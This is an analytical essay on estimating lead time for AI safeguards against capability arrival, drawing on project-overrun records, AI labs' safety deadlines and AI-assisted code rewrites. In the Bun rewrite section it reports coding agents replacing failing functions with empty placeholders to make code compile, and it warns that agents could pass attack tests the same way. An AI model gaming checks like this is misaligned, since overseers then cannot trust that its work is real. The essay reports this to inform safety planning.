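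Even so, the numbers can be compared with records from other industries. One in five IT projects worldwide takes more than 1.58 times as long as planned, so six projects would include about one such overrun, and Anthropic's list includes one. Half of the nuclear projects took more than 1.40 times as long as planned. If Anthropic's goals were like those, there would be an 11% chance that at most one of the six would exceed 1.40. This is weak evidence that goals of this kind run more like IT projects, with a median ratio near 1.0 and an occasional very long delay.

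### Promises by other developers

In February 2025 xAI (2025), the company that makes the Grok models, published a draft of its risk management framework and planned to release an updated version "within three months". The final version is dated 20 August 2025, so it took 191 days instead of 89, a ratio of 2.1. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, by ailabwatch, argues that the final version is no more demanding than the draft. It dropped the draft's thresholds for scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, but it did set other limits, such as that a model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries.

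A developer can also publish a framework before its safeguards work. ailabwatch reports that Grok 4 had no meaningful guardrails at its release in July, although xAI credited the model with strong abilities in biology and chemistry. About a week after the framework came out, the model still answered a direct request for instructions to make a nerve agent. It stopped some days later, after being public for a few weeks without this protection. The framework's ratio of 2.1 does not measure how long the protection took, because xAI had given no date for the protection.

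On 2 September 2025, OpenAI promised in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* to release controls for parents of teenage users within a month. It released them 27 days later, on 29 September, or in 0.9 of the promised time. It had begun the work earlier that year, so the 27 days cover only the end of the project.

OpenAI gave no date for a harder project, a system that estimates from a user's behaviour whether the user is under 18. It announced the system on 16 September in *Building towards age prediction* (2025), and two weeks later it expected to be building it "over the coming months". The rollout started on 20 January 2026, 126 days after the announcement, and *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) scheduled the European Union rollout for a few weeks later.

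The system did have an implied deadline. Researchers at the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights recorded that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said ChatGPT would produce erotica for verified adults from December 2025. That plan needed a reliable way to tell adults from children. OpenAI delayed the feature twice. eWeek reported that the age estimates had persistent accuracy problems, which suggests that a safeguard can be good enough to deploy but not good enough for a product that depends on it. In March 2026 the company shelved the feature indefinitely after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web.

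Many of the safety policies that AI developers promised have not been published. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish them, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published policies. Governments can look more punctual. In July 2024, the White House announced that federal agencies had completed on schedule every action due within 270 days of President Biden's order on AI. The agencies reported this themselves, and it covers many separate tasks, so it is hard to express as a single overrun ratio.

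### The European standards

The technical standards for the European Union's AI Act, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the law, have the longest delay in months. The European Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, according to a presentation from the Council of the European Union, though Euronews (2025) gave the original date as August 2025.

The forecast completion date for the standards slipped repeatedly. In August 2024 the chair of the drafting group expected to finish by the end of 2025 (Brandstätter, 2024). In April 2025 the standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, forecast 2026, and the Commission then reset the deadline to August 2026. That October, the boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional package of measures.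 They asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts and aimed to have the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026.

If that means the end of the year, the work will have taken about 43 months instead of the planned 23, or about 1.9 times as long. The estimated time remaining hardly shrank. In August 2024 the chair thought 17 months of work were left, and 14 months later the boards' target was still more than 14 months away.

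The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission will review the standards after they are published, and that following them will count as evidence of compliance only if the Commission accepts them and lists them in the Official Journal. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. After amendments that year, the Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. A safeguard team can't count on a similar extension, because nobody can amend the date when a model reaches a given capability.

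Adding the retired alignment goal (at least 1.08), the parental controls (0.9), the European standards (a projected 1.9) and xAI's framework (2.1) to Anthropic's six closed goals gives ten ratios. The median stays at 1.0, but the P80 rises from 1.02 to at least 1.9. The ten are not a random sample, since critics and reporters follow late projects more closely than punctual ones, and combining them hides differences between the four organizations' habits. The P80 of Anthropic's closed goals alone is probably too low for planning a protection, and that of the longer list may be too high.

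### Deadlines in December and January

On 3 December 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House on dates for the voluntary safety accord they had signed in September. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments.

| Due | Commitment | Days allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 28 |
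| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | 28 |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | 28 |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | 59 |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping to the accord | 59 |

All five are pending. The three December items can be met by appointing people and announcing a plan, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing anything. The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Those controls would provide real protection, but the companies have so far promised only minimum standards for them by the end of January.

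A reviewer could start a record now, with 3 December as the start date and a written test for each commitment, such as a signed contract with a named auditor. Six companies with five commitments each would give thirty entries, more than all the public ratios so far. But the six companies share one set of dates, as the 41 American railways shared one legal deadline, so a single decision in Washington to extend those dates would change every entry.

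## Calculating how much wider the gap should be

A planner can estimate possible finish dates by multiplying the planned duration by each overrun ratio in the record and counting forward from the start date. The capability forecast gives possible arrival dates. The chance of being late is the total probability of the combinations in which the safeguard finishes after the capability arrives. Starting earlier moves every finish date earlier by the same amount, so the planner can repeat the calculation for several start dates and choose the latest one with an acceptable risk.

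### A ten-month project

Suppose a team plans a safeguard that should take ten months. Based on records like those from construction, software and AI developers' own goals, the planner expects the ratio of actual to planned duration to be 1.0 (a 40% chance), 1.3 (30%), 1.8 (20%) or 3.0 (10%). Forecasters think the capability will arrive 18 (20%), 24 (20%), 30 (30%) or 42 (30%) months from today, with a median of month 30. The safeguard counts as ready if it finishes in the month the capability arrives, and for now the two dates are independent.

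Each cell in this table is the capability month minus the duration, which is the latest month the work can start and still be ready.

| Safeguard takes | Capability in month 18 (20%) | Month 24 (20%) | Month 30 (30%) | Month 42 (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months (40%) | 8 | 14 | 20 | 32 |
| 13 months (30%) | 5 | 11 | 17 | 29 |
| 18 months (20%) | 0 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 30 months (10%) | −12 | −6 | 0 | 12 |

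A negative number means the work should have started before today. Each cell's probability is its row's probability times its column's, which gives 8% for the top left cell. The risk of starting in a given month is the total probability of all the cells with a smaller number. For month 8 there are six such cells, and their probabilities total 21%.

| Start in month | Gap | Late if the work takes exactly 10 months | Late with overruns | Average months late, counting on-time cases as zero |
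|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (now) | 20 | 0% | 4% | 0.4 |
| 3.5 | 16.5 | 0% | 11% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 15 | 0% | 11% | 0.9 |
| 8 | 12 | 0% | 21% | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8 | 20% | 35% | 2.7 |
| 20 | 0 | 40% | 61% | 7.0 |

If the team starts in month 8, the planned ten months of work end in month 18, the earliest arrival date, so a planner who relies on the planned duration sees no risk. With overruns, the safeguard is late 21% of the time. Planning on the average ratio of 1.45 means starting at month 3.5, which reduces the risk to 11%, and starting now reduces it to 4%. To keep the risk at or below 10%, the team has to start now, which widens the gap from 12 months to 20. Twelve of those months cover a capability that arrives early, and the other eight cover overruns.

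A planner who allows for only one kind of uncertainty will be late much more often than they would expect from the gap. In this example, 90% of projects take no more than 18 months. A planner who allows 18 months but counts back from the median capability date starts in month 12 and is late 35% of the time. One who counts back the planned ten months from the same date starts in month 20 and is late 61% of the time.

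Single typical values can mislead in other calculations too. *Restraint-Induced Loss in Software-Intensive Enterprises* (Eslamimehr, 2026) used synthetic data to simulate what three companies would lose if they had to stop using a piece of software. Conventional estimates, which use one value for each input, fell between the 36th and 44th percentiles of the simulated losses, so they were more likely to be too low than too high.

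The month 0 answer is less exact than it looks. Because there are only four possible durations and four arrival dates, the risk changes in jumps, and every start after month 0 and up to month 5 has the same 11% risk. If the share of threefold overruns were 8% instead of 10%, starting in month 5 would carry a risk of 9.6%, and a gap of 15 months would be enough. A record of 20 or 30 projects is too small to distinguish 8% from 10%, so a planner should rerun the table with slightly different probabilities and report the range of gaps, which here is 15 to 20 months.

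### Choosing the tolerated chance of being late

The 10% limit was an assumption. One way to choose it is to compare the consequences of finishing a month early with those of finishing a month late. An early safeguard ties up staff sooner than necessary and may be out of date by the time a model needs it. A late one leaves a dangerous model unprotected or keeps a finished model off the market.

Consider moving the start one month earlier. If the safeguard would have been ready anyway, the developer pays for a month it didn't need. If the safeguard would have been late, the developer avoids a month of lateness. Moving the start earlier is worthwhile until these two effects balance, which happens when

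**tolerated chance of being late = cost of a month early ÷ (cost of a month early + cost of a month late)**

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor rule, after a seller who has to order newspapers before knowing the demand. *Integrated Framework for Long-term Elective Surgery Management under Uncertainty* (2026) applies it to the last operation of a hospital session, where an idle theatre costs less per minute than staff overtime. If a month of lateness is nine times as bad as a month of early readiness, the tolerated chance of being late is 10%.

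The people who have to accept the risk may find it easier to compare a few options than to name a cost. *A Robust Chance Constrained Approach to Surgery Scheduling* (2026) proposes a menu that matches each tolerated chance of an overrun to a longer allowance. A menu for the ten-month safeguard would look like this.

| Tolerated chance of being late | Implied cost of a month late, relative to a month early | Latest start | Gap |
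|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 times | Month 11 | 9 months |
| 20% | 4 times | Month 6 | 14 months |
| 10% | 9 times | Now | 20 months |
| 5% | 19 times | Now | 20 months |
| 2% | 49 times | Six months ago | 26 months |

Organisations accept very different risks of overrun. NASA's *NID 7120.122*, a directive that amended an older edition of the agency's rules, has managers plan and budget for a 70% chance of meeting both cost and schedule, and requires a written justification for anything lower. For High Speed 2, a British railway, decision makers asked for a 5% chance of overrun, according to *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage*. A 70% chance is probably too low for a safeguard against mass-casualty weapons, because a delay may leave a dangerous model running without the safeguard, whereas a late spacecraft usually just launches later.

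The newsvendor rule assumes that ten months of lateness cost ten times as much as one. That is reasonable if the developer holds the model back and loses revenue. If it uses the model without the safeguard, the expected number of months without protection may be a better guide than the chance of being late. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) discusses a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to cap each company's existential risk at 1% a month. If an unprotected model carried that much risk, starting the ten-month safeguard in month 8 would add about 1.5 percentage points of catastrophic risk, and starting now would add about 0.4. Starting in month 5 has the same chance of being late as starting in month 3.5, but it would add more risk because it leaves the model unprotected for longer on average.

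Someone has to control the gap once it is set. GAO's *NASA* (2026), a yearly review by the US Government Accountability Office, explains that a NASA project manager can spend part of the reserve and headquarters may hold the rest. In the safeguard example, the team could have three months of the gap, enough for a ratio of 1.3, while a senior manager holds the other 17. The team would then be less likely to expand its work to fill the time.

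### Smooth curves instead of four outcomes

A smooth curve avoids the jumps. The usual choice for durations is the lognormal distribution, which can't go below zero and has a long right-hand tail. *Bayesian-Monte Carlo Schedule Updating for Construction Digital Twins* (2026) uses it for construction tasks for those reasons. If overrun ratios are lognormal, then

**percentile = median × exp(*z*σ)**

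Here σ (sigma) measures the spread of the logarithm of the ratio, and *z* is a standard figure for each percentile, 0.84 for the P80 and 1.28 for the P90. With a median of 1.3 and σ of 0.5, the P80 is 1.98 and the P90 is 2.47, so a project planned to take one year should be allowed 24 months at the P80 and 30 at the P90. The average is the median times exp(σ²/2), or 1.47, which is only at the 60th percentile. A planner who allows for the average overrun will be late 40% of the time even if the capability date is certain.

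A record's σ is the natural logarithm of P80 ÷ P50, divided by 0.84. It is 0.54 for the worldwide IT projects, 0.45 for the nuclear projects and 0.35 for the rail projects. The nuclear record also includes higher percentiles, which we can use to test the lognormal fit. A lognormal curve through its P50 and P80 predicts a P90 of 2.48 and a P95 of 2.92, compared with actual figures of 2.45 and 2.63. The curve fits well up to the P90 and slightly overestimates the P95.

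Both dates are uncertain, so the planner needs the spread of the difference between them. Let σ₁ and σ₂ now be the standard deviations of the safeguard date and the capability date, in months, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the two dates. Then

**variance of the difference = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂**

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. If the difference is roughly normal, multiplying its standard deviation by 1.28 gives the allowance for spread that keeps the risk to 10%. The gap is this allowance plus the average overrun in months.

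Suppose each date has a standard deviation of six months. If the dates are independent, the allowance is 10.9 months. Setting a separate 90% margin for each date and adding them would give 15.4 months, which is too much because a very late safeguard seldom coincides with a very early capability. If the dates have a correlation of +0.5, they tend to be early or late together, and the allowance falls to 7.7 months. At −0.5, the safeguard tends to be late when the capability is early, and the allowance rises to 13.3 months. The sign of the correlation depends on whether faster AI progress also speeds up safeguard work.

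The ten-month example is a check on this formula. The average overrun is 4.5 months, and the standard deviations are 5.9 months for the safeguard and 8.9 months for the capability. The formula gives a gap of 18.2 months, close to the table's 20.

The formula becomes unreliable for very small risks because it treats a right-skewed duration as symmetrical. For a one-year plan with a median ratio of 1.3 and σ of 0.5, the P90 is close to 30 months under both the lognormal and the normal approximation, but the P99 is 50 months under the lognormal and only 40 under the approximation. A planner who wants a risk of 1% or 2% should instead simulate the two dates by drawing a few thousand random pairs and counting how often the safeguard is late.

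### Several parts that must all be ready

A model may need classifiers, controls on its weights, internal monitoring, an attack test and an outside review before anyone can use it safely. If each of the five has an 80% chance of being on time and their delays are independent, the chance that all five are on time is 33%.

A milestone is less likely to be met on time when more tasks lead into it, which schedulers call merge bias. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* describes the schedule for a US Coast Guard ship, in which 57 tasks led directly into one delivery milestone. The managers had listed one risk for the whole project. If each task had independently had a 99% chance of finishing on time, the milestone would have had a 56% chance of being met on time.

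A plan that requires more parts needs more time for the same level of confidence. The next table gives the time needed for a one-year plan whose parts all run in parallel and have the lognormal ratio used above.

| Parts that must all be ready | Half the time (P50) | 80% of the time | 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 months | 24 months | 30 months |
| 2 | 20 months | 29 months | 35 months |
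| 5 | 27 months | 37 months | 43 months |

A 50% chance of finishing all five parts on time requires more lead time than an 80% chance of finishing one. To be 90% sure of finishing all five on time, the developer has to be about 98% sure of each part.

This correction applies only when each part of the safeguard is a separate project with its own reference class, so that the ratios describe single parts. Ratios from whole projects already include the delays from merging, since a railway, for example, opens only when its track, signals and stations are all finished. Multiplying again would count those delays twice.

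The delays are also probably not independent. *Resource-Based Time and Cost Prediction in Project Networks* (Mirjalili, Barghi and Shadrokh Sikari, 2025) points out that the usual assumption of independent paths fails when tasks share resources. If one cause, such as a hiring freeze, delays all five parts together, the chance that all are on time could be as high as 80%. If the parts compete for the same engineers, helping one catch up delays another, and the chance could fall below 33%. Five teams that share security specialists are probably closer to the second case.

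Parts that follow one another behave differently, because their delays add up. *Why software projects take longer than you think* (Bernhardsson, 2019) gives an example of three tasks, each with a median of one week, with σ of 0.5, 1 and 2. Their total has a median of 4.0 weeks and an average of 10.2, and the most uncertain task contributes 7.4 weeks of that average. The 99th percentile is 108 weeks for the whole chain and 105 for that task alone. *From subexponential distributions to black swan dominance* (2022) gives the general result that when delays have heavy enough tails, the largest single delay approximates the total well. A planner with limited time should therefore study the part whose duration is hardest to predict, even if it is a small part of the plan.

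### Ordinary projects and disasters

The lognormal curve fits the very slowest projects poorly, such as the nuclear one that took 23 times as long as planned. The chance of such a project is less than one in a billion under the curve that fits the rest of the nuclear record, and the record has only 200 projects. Either that entry is wrong or a few projects follow a different pattern from the rest.

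A two-regime model assumes the latter. Suppose 85% of projects are ordinary, with a median ratio of 1.2 and σ of 0.35, and 15% are disasters, with a median of 4 and σ of 0.5. These invented values produce almost the same P50 and P80 as the single lognormal.

| Overrun ratio | P50 | P80 | P90 | P95 | P99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lognormal | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Two regimes | 1.3 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 8.5 |

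A planner who knew only the median and the P80 couldn't tell these two models apart, but for a one-year plan they differ by ten months at the P90 and two years at the P95. The choice of model therefore matters little if the developer accepts a 20% risk and a great deal if it wants only a 5% risk.

There is some evidence that large projects fall into two groups, those that stay on schedule and those that slip. Of the 18 NASA projects in development that GAO lists, five are delayed by between 0.6 and 4.1 years each, twelve show no delay, and one finished early. The pattern may partly reflect unfinished work, since NASA has cancelled or paused several of the on-schedule projects and others have only just set their baselines.

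*Activity networks determine project performance* (Vazquez, Pozzana and colleagues, 2022) offers a mechanism for how delays spread. A late task delays the next one only if the delay is longer than the spare time between them. The study measured how often delays exceeded the spare time in 323 schedules from 77 construction projects, and compared the result with a threshold from network mathematics. The threshold is one divided by the average number of tasks that depend directly on each task, so if that average is two, the threshold is one half. In schedules below the threshold, under 1% of tasks were late enough to affect the end date. Above it, the share rose to as much as 15%, though some schedules still had almost no such delays.

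If this mechanism also operates in safeguard work, cutting the number of dependencies could do more than adding months to the gap. For example, if a team lets each classifier ship separately, there are fewer places where one delay can cause others. The result also casts doubt on the common practice of watching only the critical path, the longest chain of tasks with no slack, because the number of tasks on that path had no significant relation to how many tasks ran seriously late. Vazquez's later model, in which removing all the slack made no visible difference, seems to conflict with this result, but it dealt mostly with delays far longer than any slack could absorb.

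Bernhardsson's software data suggest something between one regime and two. The median ratio of actual to estimated time was 1.0 and the average was 1.81, but a single lognormal did not fit because some projects were much less predictable than others. When he let σ vary from project to project, the 99th percentile was 32 times the estimate and the average was infinite. He used one dataset he found online and questions whether it is representative, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, a planner who uses one typical σ for every project will underestimate the chance of extreme overruns.

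### Weighing a few AI cases against a larger record

The share of projects that are disasters matters most, and a handful of AI projects is poor evidence about it. If one project in ten is a disaster, a record of six has a 53% chance of containing none. Those few AI projects are still worth including because they are the most similar to the planned safeguard.

A similar problem arises on supercomputers, where users have to state in advance how long each job may run. *SafeWall* (2026) sets the safety margin from a user's own past errors when there are many of them. When there are few, it pulls the margin towards the average for all users. For safeguards, a planner can do this by treating the outside record as if it were a fixed number of AI projects, *K*:

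**chance of exceeding a ratio = (*K* × outside share + number of AI projects above it) ÷ (*K* + number of AI projects)**

*K* is the number of AI projects at which the planner would trust both records equally. Twenty is a reasonable value, because the Department for Transport considers fewer than 20 projects too few for a proper forecast.

In the equal mix of IT and nuclear projects, 19% exceeded a ratio of 1.89, as did one of Anthropic's six closed goals, at 4.2. If the mix counts as 20 projects, the combined chance of exceeding 1.89 is (20 × 0.19 + 1) ÷ 26, or 18%. The P80 therefore stays close to 1.9, even though five of the six AI goals finished on time or nearly so. With the longer list of ten public AI ratios, the P80 is about 2.0. If the AI record grew to 60 projects and ten of them exceeded 1.6, the P80 would fall to about 1.6, and a one-year plan would need 19 months instead of 23.

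A few cases change the far tail much more. About 4% of the outside projects took more than three times as long as planned. Adding Anthropic's six goals raises the share to 7% because of the one slow goal. If the planner doesn't count that goal as a threefold overrun, because its plan covered only 43 days, the share falls to 3%. The planner should calculate the gap both ways and say in the plan if the answers differ by many months.

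Most of Anthropic's goals ended in documents or prototypes, so a planner might count each goal as half a project. The weights and *K* are judgements, and the planner should choose them before seeing the result.

### When no gap is long enough

As in the IT record, no gap is long enough once the share of projects that never deliver reaches the tolerated chance of being late. If the slowest 10% of projects in the ten-month example never finished, a developer that tolerates a 5% chance of being late couldn't have met that limit even by starting a year ago. If the fitted tail has no finite average, the gap can't be based on the average either, but it can still be based on a percentile.

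One remedy is to build a second, simpler safeguard alongside the main one. If the main safeguard has a 10% chance of never working and the backup has a 20% chance, there is a 2% chance that both fail, provided that they fail for unrelated reasons. A classifier and a rule that limits the model to vetted users might meet that condition, but two classifiers trained on the same data probably wouldn't. The backup also needs lead time, so the developer can't wait for the main project to fail before starting it.

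The developer can also decide in advance when to give up on an approach. Bernhardsson (2022), in *σ-driven project management*, calculates the best time to stop in a deliberately crude model where the team learns nothing until the project finishes and an almost equally good project is always waiting. The team should stop at about 15 times the estimate when σ is 0.6, at 3.2 times when σ is 1.0, and at 72% of the estimate, before the work is late, when σ is 1.4. The records from construction and IT have σ of about 0.35 to 0.55, so the calculation favours finishing routine safeguards. A research project with no proven method may well have a much higher σ. Giving up early then makes sense only if the team has another approach to the same danger, because abandoning the protection leaves the AI model exposed.

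The remaining option is to delay the capability. Gan models a company during the 18 months in which AI would go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything. The company promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to finish no more than 12 months late, so that a rival can't overtake it. This gives it 30 months in total. Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous, and reducing the danger by that factor takes at least 17.2 months of safety research, even if every chip is used for it.

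The promise holds only if the ratio of the research's actual duration to its planned duration is no more than 30 ÷ 17.2, or about 1.7. If that ratio followed the lognormal with median 1.3 and σ of 0.5, it would exceed the limit 28% of the time. Gan's proposed policy needs up to 21% more research productivity than this minimum, because the company also has to build the model. That lowers the limit to as little as about 1.4, which the same curve exceeds about 42% of the time. These percentages are only illustrations, because the inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements.

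Under Gan's policy, a company pauses development at the start and puts all its computing into safety research. It then follows its original development path a fixed number of months late, which takes a smaller share of its chips because its computing power keeps growing. A company that starts a year late needs one eighth of its computing for development instead of half, and can use much of the rest for safety. At the lowest research productivity for which the policy still works, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of five years of service. If research is as productive as the scenario assumes, a pause of 7.5 months is enough, and the loss falls to 4.1%.

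A pause of this kind widens the gap by delaying the capability date instead of starting the work earlier. A developer can still pause after a project has slipped, but a late pause can't undo the risk from models that the developer has already built and used without adequate protection.

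## Whether faster AI progress also shortens safeguard work

If AI progress is fast, the capability date will probably come early, and the gap needed then depends on whether fast progress speeds up or slows down the safeguard team. In the earlier example, a team that speeds up along with AI could manage with a gap about three months shorter than if the two dates were independent, while a team that slows down would need one over two months longer. The same question affects how well the overrun records apply to new projects, because people did nearly all the work in the recorded projects and AI agents now do a large share of software engineering.

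### Two rewrites by AI agents

Bun is a program that developers use to build and run JavaScript software. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust. In his account of the work (Bun, 2026), up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude worked at once, and two other copies reviewed each change, looking for reasons it was wrong. The job covered about 535,000 lines of code and took 11 days. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Anthropic owns Bun and had not yet released the Claude model he used, so the company had an interest in a good result.

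The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how rewriting software by hand tends to overrun. A team estimates nine months, but colleagues keep adding features to the old version, and the team has to rewrite those too. If it is lucky, it finishes after about 18 months, an overrun ratio of 2.0. An 11-day rewrite leaves little time for new features to pile up, so AI may reduce overruns as well as durations when growing scope is the cause.

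The newsletter also lists what made the job possible: an engineer who knew the code very well, a willingness to spend a lot (about $165,000 at list prices), and tests so thorough that passing them meant the program worked. Bun's tests make over a million checks. Few safeguards have tests this thorough, though automated searches for jailbreaks come close, and they probably explain why Anthropic met its red-teaming goal early. Even with good tests, the agents took shortcuts. When Sumner told them to get the code to compile, they replaced failing functions with empty placeholders, and he had to add a rule telling the reviewing copies to reject such workarounds. Agents working on a classifier could pass an attack test in a similar way, and the team might not notice until a real attacker got through.

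GitHub made a similar change when it used AI to help rewrite in Rust the program that runs its Copilot coding agent. The rewrite took about 14.5 weeks for more than 800,000 lines, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). People reviewed the changes, which went in as 128 batches, and GitHub kept releasing new versions throughout. Jovanović's *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026) reports that headlines credited one engineer and $120,000 of AI use. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026), Toub wrote that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents. If the rewrite would have taken a team a year by hand, as Sumner guessed for Bun, the agents were between three and four times as fast.

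The 11 days that make Bun look much faster than GitHub cover only the work up to when Sumner merged the new code into the project's main copy. He wrote that he was not yet confident enough to release it. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, began using it on 17 June, and Willison (2026), in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, confirmed this by finding names of Rust files in his own installation. Bun (2026) announced the stable release, version 1.4, on 20 August.

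| Finish line for Bun | Days from start | Compared with one year by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Merged into the main copy | 11 | 33 times as fast |
| Running inside Claude Code | 45 | 8 times as fast |
| Stable public release | 109 | 3 times as fast |

GitHub's project took 14.5 weeks, or about 101 days, and Bun's took 109, so the two needed roughly the same time to reach a version that customers could rely on. Bun's 109 days overstate what the rewrite alone needed, because version 1.4 also contained new features and fixes for more than 2,900 issues. Still, 11 days is the wrong figure for planning a safeguard, because after the merge Bun went through 11 rounds of security review and fixed 19 known faults that the rewrite had introduced. A safeguard needs at least as much checking before anyone should depend on it.

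### Faster work and better forecasts

Neither rewrite shows whether teams that use AI can predict how long their work will take. Nobody attempted either job by hand, so Sumner's estimate of a year can't serve as a baseline. He originally planned to spend a week finding out whether the model could do it, and the rewrite took 11 days, about 1.6 times as long.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial for METR that measured developers' forecasts as well as their work. It covered 16 developers and 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average. The developers had worked on the same large software projects for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use it. Most used the code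 editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. These tools are now badly out of date, so the trial's result for speed is mostly of historical interest.

| | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% shorter |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% shorter |
| Forecast by the developers | 24% shorter |
| Developers' own estimate after the study | 20% shorter |
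| Measured | 19% longer |

The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found evidence that five contributed. Several were specific to the setting, such as the projects' large size and strict quality standards. The researchers warned that later models might well speed up the same developers.

The developers' mistaken expectation that AI would speed up their work matters more for lead time than the slowdown does. Suppose a safeguard team would need twelve months without AI and cuts its plan by 24%, to about nine months, to allow for AI help. If the work then takes 19% longer than it would have without AI, it lasts just over 14 months, an overrun ratio of 1.57. Any optimism in the original twelve months would add to the overrun. The developers still believed after they finished that AI had helped, so experience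 alone would not have corrected their next plan.

METR (2026) reported in February that developers were probably faster with AI by then, but that it could not tell from its new data by how much. The second experiment began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and covered more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more), so neither result rules out no effect.

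The true gain is probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing from the data. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once and could not say how long a single task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

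By mid-2026 some AI-assisted work was clearly fast, but its forecasts could still be poor. On 24 June Sumner announced that Bun 1.4 would ship on 7 July. Piirainen, a developer who uses Bun, lists the later promises in a critical post, *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*. They include, on 7 August, "1 more PR to merge"; on 15 August, a delay until Monday; and on 17 August, "tomorrow". Bun 1.4 shipped on 20 August, 57 days after the announcement instead of the planned 13, a ratio of 4.4. The short plan exaggerates the ratio, as it did for Anthropic's 43-day goal, and the slip itself was 44 days. The delay came after the fast part of the project, while the team was fixing faults and adding features.

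Sumner had also been too pessimistic. While the new code still did not work, he wrote on Hacker News that there was "a very high chance all this code gets thrown out completely" (quoted a few days later by another user, legerdemain). The code became the main version of Bun within about two weeks. When a tool improves this quickly, even the person running the project can't tell whether a job will take days or fail.

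Overrun ratios from human teams are probably still a reasonable guide, as long as the planner applies them to the shorter plan. With the blended P80 ratio of about 1.9, a twelve-month plan needs 23 months. If AI halves the plan to six months, the same ratio gives about 11 months, and the allowance for overruns shrinks from 11 months to five. The planner has no evidence yet that AI also lowers the ratio.

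### What AI leaves as slow as before

A safeguard seldom consists only of code, and as AI speeds up some of the work, the parts it doesn't speed up soon take most of the time. In this invented example, engineering takes six months of a twelve-month plan. Faster AI progress shortens the engineering but also makes the capability arrive sooner. All figures are in months except those in the last column.

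| AI help | Engineering | Attack tests and fixes | Security hardware | Outside review | Planned total | Capability arrives after | Largest overrun ratio that is still on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 18 | 1.5 |
| Good | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 9 | 1.5 |
| Extreme | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.0 |

With good AI help, the plan and the time to the capability both halve, so the project can absorb the same percentage overrun. But its margin is only three months, so a four-month delay in delivering hardware would now make it late. With extreme help, the team has no margin. Making the engineers even faster could save at most half a month, because hardware and review take four of the 4.5 months.

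Several kinds of work resemble those two columns. A newly hired security engineer has to leave another job and learn the company's systems. Hardware has to come from a factory, and the physical security of a data centre involves locks, guards and building work. Anthropic's unfinished physical controls in its high-security environment were of this kind.

Outside audits depend on a few organisations with limited staff. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, says the group is "investing heavily in hiring". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's. If several companies did so at the same time, the evaluators would probably become a bottleneck that no company could remove by itself.

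Getting departments to agree may be the slowest part of safeguard work. Sumner could commit Bun to Rust by merging the code, but a new limit on access to model weights needs the consent of the researchers, engineers and managers whose work it makes harder. Agents can't give that consent for them. People also limit the pace where they insist on reading what agents write. Piirainen counted over 5,000 open proposals for changes to Bun, compared with 441 for React, a widely used tool for building web pages.

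### How an early capability can delay safeguards

Faster progress can also make safeguard work take longer. A company whose models are improving quickly has more releases to prepare and more incidents to investigate, and much of that work is done by the same security and safety staff who work on safeguards. Anthropic's largest overrun came from moving staff to other security work, but the company did not attribute the move to fast AI progress. The case shows only how easily staff can be moved off a project, even one with a target date.

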